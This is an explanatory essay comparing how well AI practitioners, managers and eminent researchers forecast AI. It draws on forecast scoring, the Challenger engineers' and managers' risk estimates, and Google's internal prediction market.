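# Do the people who build AI forecast it better than managers and eminent researchers?

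## The three comparisons and how forecasts are scored

Some of the people who make predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) train, test or program the systems themselves. Others manage that work and answer for its budget and deadlines, and a few are eminent researchers or company heads whose opinions reach newspapers and parliaments. Governments, investors and laboratories plan around these predictions, so it matters whether the people who build AI forecast it better than the other two groups.

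Hardly anyone has scored AI builders against their own superiors on the same questions. The closest evidence comes from Space Shuttle engineers and managers, Google employees, intelligence analysts, software developers, professors and students predicting the results of experiments, old technology forecasts, forecasting tournaments, surveys of AI researchers, and the public predictions of laboratory heads. Many of these cases compare people who differ in several ways at once, so it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from them.

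### Role, rank and fame

People tend to run three traits of a forecaster together. Role is the kind of work someone does: a practitioner does the technical work itself, while a manager directs it and answers for its schedule, budget or results. Rank is the position someone holds. Fame is how widely other people know them. (A "senior figure" has high rank or a big reputation, and may or may not still do technical work.) In an imagined laboratory the three come apart like this:

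| Person | Role | Rank | Fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | trains models | junior | unknown |
| Ben | manages a department of thirty | high | unknown |
| Dara | trains models, after fifteen years | high | unknown |
| Chen | trains models, and once won a major prize | high | famous |

If Ana forecasts better than Ben, her hands-on work might explain it, but she is also junior, probably younger, and has less to lose from a wrong answer. Comparing Dara with Ben is a fairer test of role, since both rank high and neither is famous. Ana and Dara do the same work, so comparing them tests the effect of rank. Comparing Chen with Dara roughly isolates the effect of fame, although a prize-winner may also be cleverer.

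Careless labels have already produced one well-known false result. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates for human-level AI, repeating a finding that Armstrong and Sotala had published in 2012. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet. The dataset of 95 predictions had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently took for one recorded how each person had argued, for instance from a model or from bare expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still quote the claim as evidence about experts in *Artificial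 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. When Grace split the predictions by the predictors' actual backgrounds, the groups looked fairly different, though this doesn't show which of them was more accurate.

### What each group knows, and what can mislead it

Practitioners see results before they are published, and they also see failures, many of which are never published. This can give them a large advantage in forecasting. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups had confirmed it by the next day. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes Alpöge's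 timeline of the work, which ends on 16 November with the generalised form of the hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035 one week earlier. For about four days, anyone who had seen that timeline could have beaten those forecasters by nine years without any skill at forecasting.

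That advantage comes from having more information, so it is only weak evidence of better judgement. It can also be worth money. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred its employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets and then fired a worker who did so.

Being close to the work gives Ana a narrow view. Ana knows one training run thoroughly but may not know that the data centre is eight months late, or that a team two floors up has just got a rival method working. After spending two years on a method, Ana also has a reason to be optimistic about it.

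Ben sees many projects side by side, along with the budgets and hiring plans, and remembers how late the last five deliveries were. Armstrong and colleagues write that project managers and other leaders often estimate the length of projects quite well, provided they are not directly involved. But a manager usually is involved and has promised somebody a date, which can lead to optimism bias, a systematic tilt towards outcomes that suit the forecaster's own project or employer. Ben is also further from the work, and hears about a failing experiment only if someone mentions it.

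*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how the field has swung since the 1950s between "AI springs" of optimistic predictions and heavy investment and "AI winters" of disappointment and reduced funding. Senior figures who have lived through two winters have good reason to doubt the next spring, but they may keep doubting it after the evidence has changed. Changing their minds is even harder if they have spent ten years telling interviewers that a method is a dead end. Company heads are tempted to be too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest most in AI are often the ones that announce the shortest timelines, so their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other, and neither is independent evidence for the other.

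Fame also affects the audience. Armstrong and colleagues warn of the halo effect, which is assuming that someone skilled in one domain is skilled in another. They recommend reading a prediction without knowing who made it or, if that isn't possible, imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury made it.

A forecaster may also have seen many earlier cases without using them. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement for Israeli high schools. After about a year, everyone on the team, including its curriculum expert, a dean of education named Seymour Fox, privately wrote down how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that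 he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average, and the book took eight more years.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first method the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman admits that its near-perfect accuracy in this case was a fluke, and he argues for the outside view on more general grounds. Fox's part in the story is the most relevant to the question of seniority. He knew from long experience how similar cases had turned out, but his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's, and he did not use the outside view until somebody asked.

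Organisations routinely make the same mistake. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, attributes over-optimistic forecasts to decision makers who treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Film executives, for example, often build a detailed case for a particular film and look at comparable films only after they have formed an impression, if at all, according to McKinsey Quarterly.

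### What people forecast

"Forecasting AI" covers at least six kinds of prediction: the result of an experiment, the date of a delivery, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems), the method that will win out, the arrival of human-level AI, and the effects of all this on society. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a table by the psychologist James Shanteau of the conditions under which experts judge well. Repetition, prompt feedback and problems that break into parts all help, while experts do badly on unique events without feedback. By that standard, Ana should become quite good at predicting experiments, because she has perhaps fifty a year to learn from. Nobody gets that much practice at predicting which method will dominate the next decade, and human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all.

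The same authors separate "grind", where enough work and resources will reach the goal, from "insight", where someone must first have a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought would be very hard to date in advance, and the 2035 forecast supports their view.

Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They also warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones, and they see no empirical basis for deciding whether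 knowledge of AI or forecasting skill matters more in predicting AGI. So even if practitioners predict next month's experiments very well, that would be weak evidence that their dates for AGI are accurate, and weaker evidence that their views on unemployment are.

### How to score a forecast

For a date or a quantity, the simplest measure is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. Kahneman's team said two years and needed eight, an error of six. If forecasters give ranges, one can check interval coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth. Someone who offers 80% ranges should catch the outcome about eight times in ten. (Coverage alone is easy to game. A range from tomorrow to the year 2300 will nearly always succeed.)

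For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If two of three events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance scores (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49)/3 = 0.223, and one who gave each a 90% chance scores (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81)/3 = 0.277. The more confident forecaster was closer on two of the three events but still does worse, because squaring gives more weight to the large error on the third.

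That severity has a purpose. The forecasting platform Metaculus shows what goes wrong without it: in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a naive rule simply pays people the probability that they gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks that a die has a 17% chance of showing a six then earns 0.72 on average for saying so, and 0.80 for saying 5%. The rule rewards exaggeration. A *proper* scoring rule gives the best expected score to people who report what they really believe, a definition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) finds already in a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. The Brier score is proper, and the proof is short. If someone believes $p$ and reports $q$, the penalty they should expect is

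$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The reported number affects only the last term, which vanishes when $q = p$.

A good Brier score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) splits the score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. In the example, the uncertainty term is ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.222 for every forecaster. Miscalibration adds 0.001 for the 70% forecaster and 0.054 for the 90% forecaster. Neither shows any discrimination, because each gave all three events the same probability. A forecaster who said 80% for the two events that happened and 40% for the one that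 didn't would score 0.08.

Suppose that half of the laboratory's experiments work. Ana can sort them into a promising half, of which 75% work, and a doubtful half, of which 25% do, but she overstates the difference and gives the first half a 99% chance of working and the second half 1%. Chen can't tell the experiments apart and says 50% every time. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.245 for Ana and 0.25 for Chen. Ana's forecasts are still more useful, because her overconfidence is easy to correct once someone has measured it, whereas no adjustment can supply the knowledge that Chen lacks.

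Three events are also far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if each event really had a 90% chance of happening and the events were independent, someone who forecast 90% for each would still miss at least one of the three about 27% of the time.

### Baselines and common questions

A score of 0.223 means little without a baseline. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time, which is better than the 90% forecaster in the example did. For technology, better baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent trend. Sarma and colleagues cite one such trend from the evaluation organisation METR: from 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. A laboratory insider who predicts another doubling in seven months may well be right, but extrapolation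 gives the same forecast. Extrapolation cannot predict breaks in the trend, so inside knowledge should help there, if it helps at all.

The forecasters also need to answer the same questions. If Ana predicts events that happen 5% of the time, and says 5% each time, her long-run Brier score will be about 0.048. If Chen predicts events that happen half the time, and says 50% each time, Chen's score will be 0.25. Ana's score is about five times better, but she has shown no more skill. The "peer score" on Metaculus deals with this by comparing each forecast only with other people's forecasts on the same question. Timing matters too, because a forecast made the day before an event has an unfair advantage over one made a year before.

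### How remembered hits make false prophets

On any single question, the forecaster who took the most extreme position on the right side scores highest. Metaculus gives the example of someone who believes an event has an 80% chance. If the event happens, saying 99% earns 99 points and saying 80% earns 68, so an audience that looks only at the hit sees the exaggerator do better. On average, though, the exaggerator can expect to lose 34 points, while the honest forecaster can expect to gain 28.

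Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang conclude in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of *poor* forecasting ability. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Extreme outcomes are rare, and the people most likely to predict them are those who overreact to the information they have, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. In the newspaper's quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the people closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate overall. Contrarians with one or two spectacular hits gained the reputation for wisdom, though they were wrong more often than not, according to Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

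Suppose a breakthrough comes in one year out of ten, and every January one forecaster gives it a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. Over the decade, the first has a Brier score of 0.73 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Yet someone who looked only at the breakthrough year would think the first was the better forecaster.

Memory makes the selection worse. Armstrong and colleagues note that people edit their recollections until they seem to have been right all along, so only the prediction as written at the time should count. This is no reason to favour obscure forecasters over eminent ones, because their successes are selected too. After a surprise, somebody will usually find an old post in which a junior engineer predicted it, but nobody looks for the posts by junior engineers who predicted something else.

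## Space Shuttle engineers and managers on the risk of losing a vehicle

The best-known case of engineers and managers giving numerical estimates of the same technical risk comes from NASA. On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, collected estimates of how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that the estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher ones coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

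### Where the estimates came from

Feynman drew on testimony, NASA documents and conversations rather than a survey. Most of the estimates were for a single part of the vehicle.

The main source on the two solid-fuel boosters was Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had to decide whether a shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Ullian found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Because that count included early faults in new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care could reduce the rate to a little under 1 in 100. Ullian settled on about 1 in 100.

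NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote in 1985 that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with their own engineers' much higher estimates of the risk.

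For the main engines, Feynman worked from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so that makes 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems that NASA already knew about and hadn't solved. Other people's estimates for the engines varied enormously:

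| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Estimates by engineers at Rocketdyne and Marshall differed by a factor of more than 30. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines at first hand, but their employer sold those engines, and their estimate was closer to management's than to Marshall's. They may have been optimistic despite their technical work.

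The story people usually retell, described by Feynman (1987), involves only four people. At a meeting at Marshall, Feynman asked them to write down the chance that engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The fourth, Judson Lovingood, was a manager. He had just assured Feynman that engineers and managers did not disagree about the engines, because he had trained as an engineer himself. Lovingood wrote that the risk could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said that he was 100% confident, then "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

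This is one manager's answer, given in front of colleagues after he had first declined to give a number, so it is weak evidence of what he believed and even weaker evidence of what managers in general believed. But according to Feynman, senior NASA officials had already used the same figure, 1 in 100,000, when they told Ullian that the explosive charges were unnecessary.

### Two losses in 135 flights

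NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles. The second was Columbia, lost in 2003 with another crew of seven. Johnson (2012), in *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, attributes that loss to debris striking its heat protection during ascent.

If every flight carries the same independent risk $p$, the binomial formula gives the chance of two or more losses as one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

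$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1-(1-p)^{135}-135\,p\,(1-p)^{134}.$$

For $p$ = 1 in 100, this probability is 1 − 0.2575 − 0.3511 = 0.391, or about 39%. For $p$ = 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.0000009, or roughly one in a million, so management's figure is not credible. The record gives much weaker grounds for choosing among the other figures, since a 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

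The Brier score barely distinguishes the two forecasts. Forecasting 1 in 100 before every flight would score 0.0146, and forecasting 1 in 100,000 would score 0.0148. The score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so 1% and 0.001% score almost the same because both are close to zero, even though the difference matters a great deal to astronauts. For rare disasters, it is better to compare how probable each forecast made the actual record.

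Feynman gathered the engineers' figures for the engines after Challenger, when anyone would have been more pessimistic about shuttles. A fairer test leaves out the first 25 flights and uses only the 110 that followed, one of which ended in a loss. The chance of at least one loss in those 110 flights was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but only 0.11% if it was management's 1 in 100,000, so management's estimate still does very badly.

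The shuttle's record does not favor the engineers on the narrower question Feynman put to the four people at Marshall, which was about the main engines. Neither loss began there. If engine failure destroyed a shuttle on one flight in 200, there was a 51% chance of 135 flights without such a loss, while Lovingood's figure made that outcome nearly certain. The record therefore fits Lovingood's answer about twice as well as the engineers', which is far too small a difference to settle who was right. The case against management rests on its figure for the whole vehicle.

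### Were the engineers too hopeful as well?

The risk of losing a shuttle changed over the course of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a study from NASA's Johnson Space Center, used thirty years of knowledge to calculate in retrospect the risk at each stage. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after disasters had exposed its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results, which put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report of the same NASA work with slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. By 2011 the risk had fallen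 to 1 in 90.

The engineers who put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 underestimated it about tenfold for the shuttle flying in 1986. Their estimate was about right for the shuttle by the time NASA retired it 25 years later.

These figures come from a model whose makers knew about both accidents, but they are consistent with what happened. If the risk per flight were 1 in 10, a fleet would have about a 27% chance of losing no more than one vehicle in 25 flights.

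John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues tested a similar claim by removing from the model what the two accidents had taught NASA. They found that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. Such an assessment would therefore have put the risk at about 1 in 50. The engineers underestimated that figure by a factor of two, and the other factor of five came from dangers that people had missed or underrated.

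Some early estimates came closer. Benjamin and colleagues list one risk analysis, by Weatherwax, that gave 1 in 35, though another, by Wiggins, gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Ullian's count, taken at face value, was better than any estimate the engineers gave. If a mature solid rocket fails once in 50 flights and each shuttle has two, the boosters alone bring the risk to about 1 in 25. Estimating from past failures is what Kahneman calls the outside view. It has a particular advantage with machines because past failures include kinds that nobody had thought of beforehand, whereas an engineer reasoning from the parts can add up only the known faults.

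Ullian had 2,900 launches to count, however, and nobody has a list like that for the direction of a research field.

### How the danger came to look acceptable

Challenger was lost because a joint in one of its boosters failed. The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. On several earlier flights, gas had burned partway through a ring. The shuttle came back each time, and officials took this as a sign that the burning was tolerable.

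NASA officials justified flying despite O-ring erosion by claiming a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers design a beam to be stronger than necessary so that it won't crack at all, and once it cracks, that margin is gone. The same was true of the O-rings, which weren't designed to erode.

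The shuttle's successful flights were very weak evidence of its safety. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. Although the record must have felt reassuring, 24 flights were too few to distinguish between the two estimates.

NASA also had a financial reason to keep flying. It had told Congress that the shuttle would cover much of its own cost by carrying commercial satellites, which required frequent launches. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission found "unrelenting pressure" for more flights while NASA was cutting safety programmes. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, could earn up to 14% of its contract's value for low costs and timely delivery, but at most 1% for its safety record. Feynman theorised that NASA's leaders had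 exaggerated the shuttle's abilities to Congress and preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better, though he admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, uses testimony to trace the last warning before the launch. On the afternoon of 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the night in Florida would be far below freezing, and they feared that cold rubber would not seal. In a first conference call with Marshall, they argued for a delay. Lovingood, the manager who later gave Feynman the figure of 1 in 100,000, took this as a recommendation to postpone and advised telling more senior officials. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and chose not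 to tell those officials.

In a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, which they thought "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's team left the call to confer, and its executives reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Feynman recalled that Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, changed his mind after somebody told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". The officials who gave final approval never heard about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

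### Vaughan's reply

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that NASA's managers followed its rules throughout, including the rules about what to report. She had gone to the archives expecting to find that they had broken rules to keep to a schedule, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each time a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers together analysed the damage, found a local cause, fixed it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Each step looked reasonable, but over the years they came to accept things that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She thinks the pressure to fly shaped the judgement of engineers as well as managers.

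In her account of the final evening, the Thiokol engineers objected to the launch but did not predict the disaster, although some people remember them as having foreseen it. Their hurriedly prepared charts contained errors that undercut their own argument. All but one of them left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe, and the one who did fear a catastrophe had said nothing during the call. They were still right to object, because even a 1 in 20 risk of disaster would be reason enough to oppose a launch.

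Some engineers had also misjudged the risk earlier. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes how two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, warned in January 1978 that the joint could leak and fail catastrophically, and asked for a redesign. Thiokol's engineers rejected the analysis. Marshall's managers mistakenly sided with Thiokol's engineers, partly because they thought the company knew more about solid rockets. The chapter relies heavily on what Marshall's managers said in their own defence, so its lenient view of them calls for some caution, but the warnings and Thiokol's replies date from years before the accident.

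The people closest to the boosters also did not make full use of their data. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against booster damage for all the launches and found a clear relationship. Vaughan notes that the working group had the data for this chart before the launch but nobody made it.

Engineers and managers were not at odds in every part of the shuttle programme. When Feynman examined the flight software, he found that the two groups communicated well and that neither had lowered its standards. That team might have become the better-known example if a different commissioner had investigated a different accident.

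The commission looked for warnings about the part that had failed and found them, but other engineers had worried about other parts. Feynman was told that the people who worked on the main engines kept their fingers crossed on every flight, and that when they saw Challenger explode, they were all sure the engines had caused it.

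## Tenure and rank among Google employees and intelligence analysts

The shuttle case includes only a handful of estimates and two accidents, too few to score any individual forecaster. Much larger records exist for Google, which logged about 70,000 bets by its staff, and for a Canadian intelligence unit, which logged more than 1,500 written forecasts. Both records include some information on the forecasters' job, rank or length of service.

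### How Google's market worked

In April 2005 a few Google employees opened an internal prediction market, where their colleagues could bet play money on company events. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed its first two and a half years in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. Cowgill had helped create the market, and the other two were academic economists.

Each quarter the organisers posted about 25 to 30 questions, such as how many people would be using Gmail by the end of June, each with two to five possible answers. A share in the correct answer paid one "Gooble" at the end of the quarter, and shares in the other answers paid nothing. If shares in "the product launches on time" trade at 0.60, someone who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain by buying, because each share is worth 0.75 on average by their estimate, and someone who thinks the chance is 40%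 expects to gain by selling. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so it is a rough average of the traders' probabilities.

Google then converted the Goobles into raffle tickets for $10,000 worth of prizes, about $25 to $100 per active trader. Each extra Gooble added the same amount to a trader's chances. A single prize for the richest trader would have encouraged wild bets, since only an extreme result would have won.

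Of the 6,425 people with an account, 1,463 ever placed a trade. Compared with Google employees as a whole, traders were about 2.5 times as likely to have taken part in a code review, in which programmers check each other's work, and nearly four times as likely to subscribe to the poker mailing list. Traders had also been at Google longer than other staff and were slightly closer to the chief executive in the reporting hierarchy.

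A third of the 270 questions were for fun, including one about the reviews of a *Star Wars* film. The rest covered user numbers, product quality ratings, launch dates, office openings and news from elsewhere in the industry.

### Optimism about deadlines

Prices matched how often answers came true fairly well, with one large exception. On questions with two answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only 20% of the time, weighting each question by its trades.

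Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, extended the analysis and added markets at the carmaker Ford and at Koch Industries, a producer of fuels and basic materials. They traced Google's optimism bias to questions about whether projects would finish on schedule, where traders overpriced success by about 24 percentage points. They found no significant optimism about product quality or user numbers. In markets on outside news, Google's traders were too pessimistic about the company's prospects.

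Only 38 questions dealt with project completion, so bad luck might explain some of this. Cowgill and colleagues reply that Google's share price more than tripled over the period, which suggests the two years weren't disappointing. But a company can prosper while finishing its projects late, so this is weak evidence about deadlines. Their evidence on mood is better. After a day on which the share price rose by 2%, traders priced good outcomes another 3 to 4 points too high, although they can't have learned much from that rise about whether a team would finish its code. The effect then disappeared.

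Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* reports the same optimistic bias in a second internal market, which opened in 2020 and attracted about 15,000 bettors.

By contrast, Koch's 57 traders showed hardly any bias. The company had picked them for their expertise, and they bet almost entirely on outside events such as unemployment figures and commodity prices. Ford staff overestimated how well focus groups would like proposed car features, including a built-in vacuum cleaner. But Ford traders could express optimism only by buying, so those results may reflect a preference for buying over selling. In the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) single out only Google for its optimism and call Koch "Firm X".

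### Who was optimistic, and who made money

Google's personnel records made it possible to examine which employees were responsible for the bias, and the table gives the main estimates. The first column of numbers shows how strongly each trait was associated with betting on good outcomes for Google, on a scale where buying the best outcome is +1 and buying the worst is −1. The second shows the difference in return per share, where 100 points is one Gooble. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

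| Trait of the trader | Optimism | Return (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the project in question | +0.13 (0.10) | −1.3 (4.6) |
| Friend of someone who does | +0.14 (0.07) | −2.7 (1.9) |
| Writes code | −0.02 (0.09) | +8.8 (3.3) |
| Joined Google one year later | +0.07 (0.03) | −0.3 (1.3) |
| Works at headquarters | −0.18 (0.09) | +3.8 (2.5) |
| One level further from the chief executive | +0.01 (0.02) | +2.3 (0.9) |

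The last row comes from Cowgill and colleagues and the others from Cowgill and Zitzewitz.

Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on good outcomes, though this tendency is clearly distinguishable from zero only for the friends, and they made no systematic profit or loss. This is surprising if hands-on knowledge matters, since they knew how the work was going. They may have been overconfident about their own team. They may also have bet on their project to impress management, in which case their trades don't reveal what they believed. The estimate of project members' profit is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 8.

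Cowgill and Zitzewitz write that software engineers with long service at headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable than other traders. But in their separate estimates for each trait, traders with long service were less optimistic and, less certainly, so were those at headquarters. Traders who wrote code were more profitable, but about as optimistic as everyone else.

The coders made part of their money by selling favourites. Google's traders tended to overprice whichever answer was ahead, and coders were more willing than others to sell it. A rough calculation from the two papers' estimates suggests that this accounts for about 40% of the coders' advantage. Noticing that favourites are overpriced is a forecasting skill, but it depends more on a feel for statistics than on knowledge of a particular product.

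Some profits required no opinion about the future at all. If other traders are offering 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 for the three possible answers to a question, anyone can buy a complete set of shares from Google for 1 Gooble and sell them separately for 1.05. One employee wrote a program to look for such opportunities, and it ended up taking part in about half of all trades. (Cowgill and colleagues made a separate allowance for this trader, so the program isn't behind the coders' results.)

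Many questions also had little to do with the traders' main jobs. The market therefore provides decent evidence that programmers, as a group, bet more successfully than their non-programming colleagues, but no evidence that working on something helps people predict it. The project members' results weakly suggest that it makes their predictions worse.

New hires were the most optimistic employees. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they mistook goals for forecasts. Google officially advised teams to set quarterly goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, which longer-serving employees knew but new hires probably didn't. Yet recent hires earned about as much in the market as longer-serving employees, because they too sold more than they bought and so avoided some of the market's other mistakes.

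### Distance from the chief executive

Google's hierarchy ran from one to seven steps below the chief executive, and each further step down was associated with returns about 2.3 points higher. The difference between someone two steps below the chief executive and someone five steps below is therefore about 7 points, nearly as large as the advantage of coders. The estimate holds constant whether people wrote code, when they joined, where they worked and how often they had traded before, so the tendency of coders to be junior does not fully explain it. The 2008 paper does not discuss this estimate, although it is the one most relevant to rank.

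The figure has a p-value of about 0.01, but it is one of 35 estimates in the same analysis, and one or two of those should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also left rank out when they re-estimated the effects of traders' characteristics. The figure deserves some weight, but less than if someone had set out to test it.

The reason for the gap is also unclear. At NASA, managers' estimates were much more optimistic than engineers'. At Google, rank made no detectable difference to optimism, so the higher-ranking traders must have lost money for some other reason. Perhaps they were busier and checked prices less often, or cared less about winning a raffle ticket. Distance from the chief executive also isn't a measure of whether someone is a manager. In the imagined laboratory, for example, Dara might well be at the same level as Ben.

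### The market against managers and official experts

The way the organisers wrote their questions allows a more direct comparison with managers. For a question about Gmail users, for example, they asked Gmail's product manager to divide the possible outcomes into five equally likely ranges. The midpoint of the middle range is a reasonable stand-in for the manager's median forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared these midpoints with market prices from the first day of trading and found that the market's squared error was 27% lower across 52 questions.

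The comparison is somewhat unfair to the managers. They were helping to set up a game, not making an official forecast, and may have spent ten minutes on it. The traders also went second, so they could infer from the five ranges roughly what the manager expected and needed only to correct it.

Neither excuse applies at Ford, where professional forecasters predict weekly sales so that the company can plan production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the official forecasts for six car models over 13 weeks with those of a prediction market open to staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design, most of whom had no access to the official figures. The market's squared error was about 25% lower, which means its typical miss was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, the result is suggestive at best (p = 0.104). The best combination of the two gave the official forecasts about half as much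 weight as the market's, so they still contained information that the traders had missed.

Both comparisons pit a crowd against one person or a small team, which gives the crowd a large head start. If nine people make equally large and independent errors, the squared error of their average is only a ninth of what each would score alone. The market at Ford could therefore have beaten the official expert even if every trader in it was a worse forecaster. (Errors inside a company are not independent, which shrinks the advantage. At Google, having a colleague ten feet away who had already bet on an outcome made a trader 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side.)

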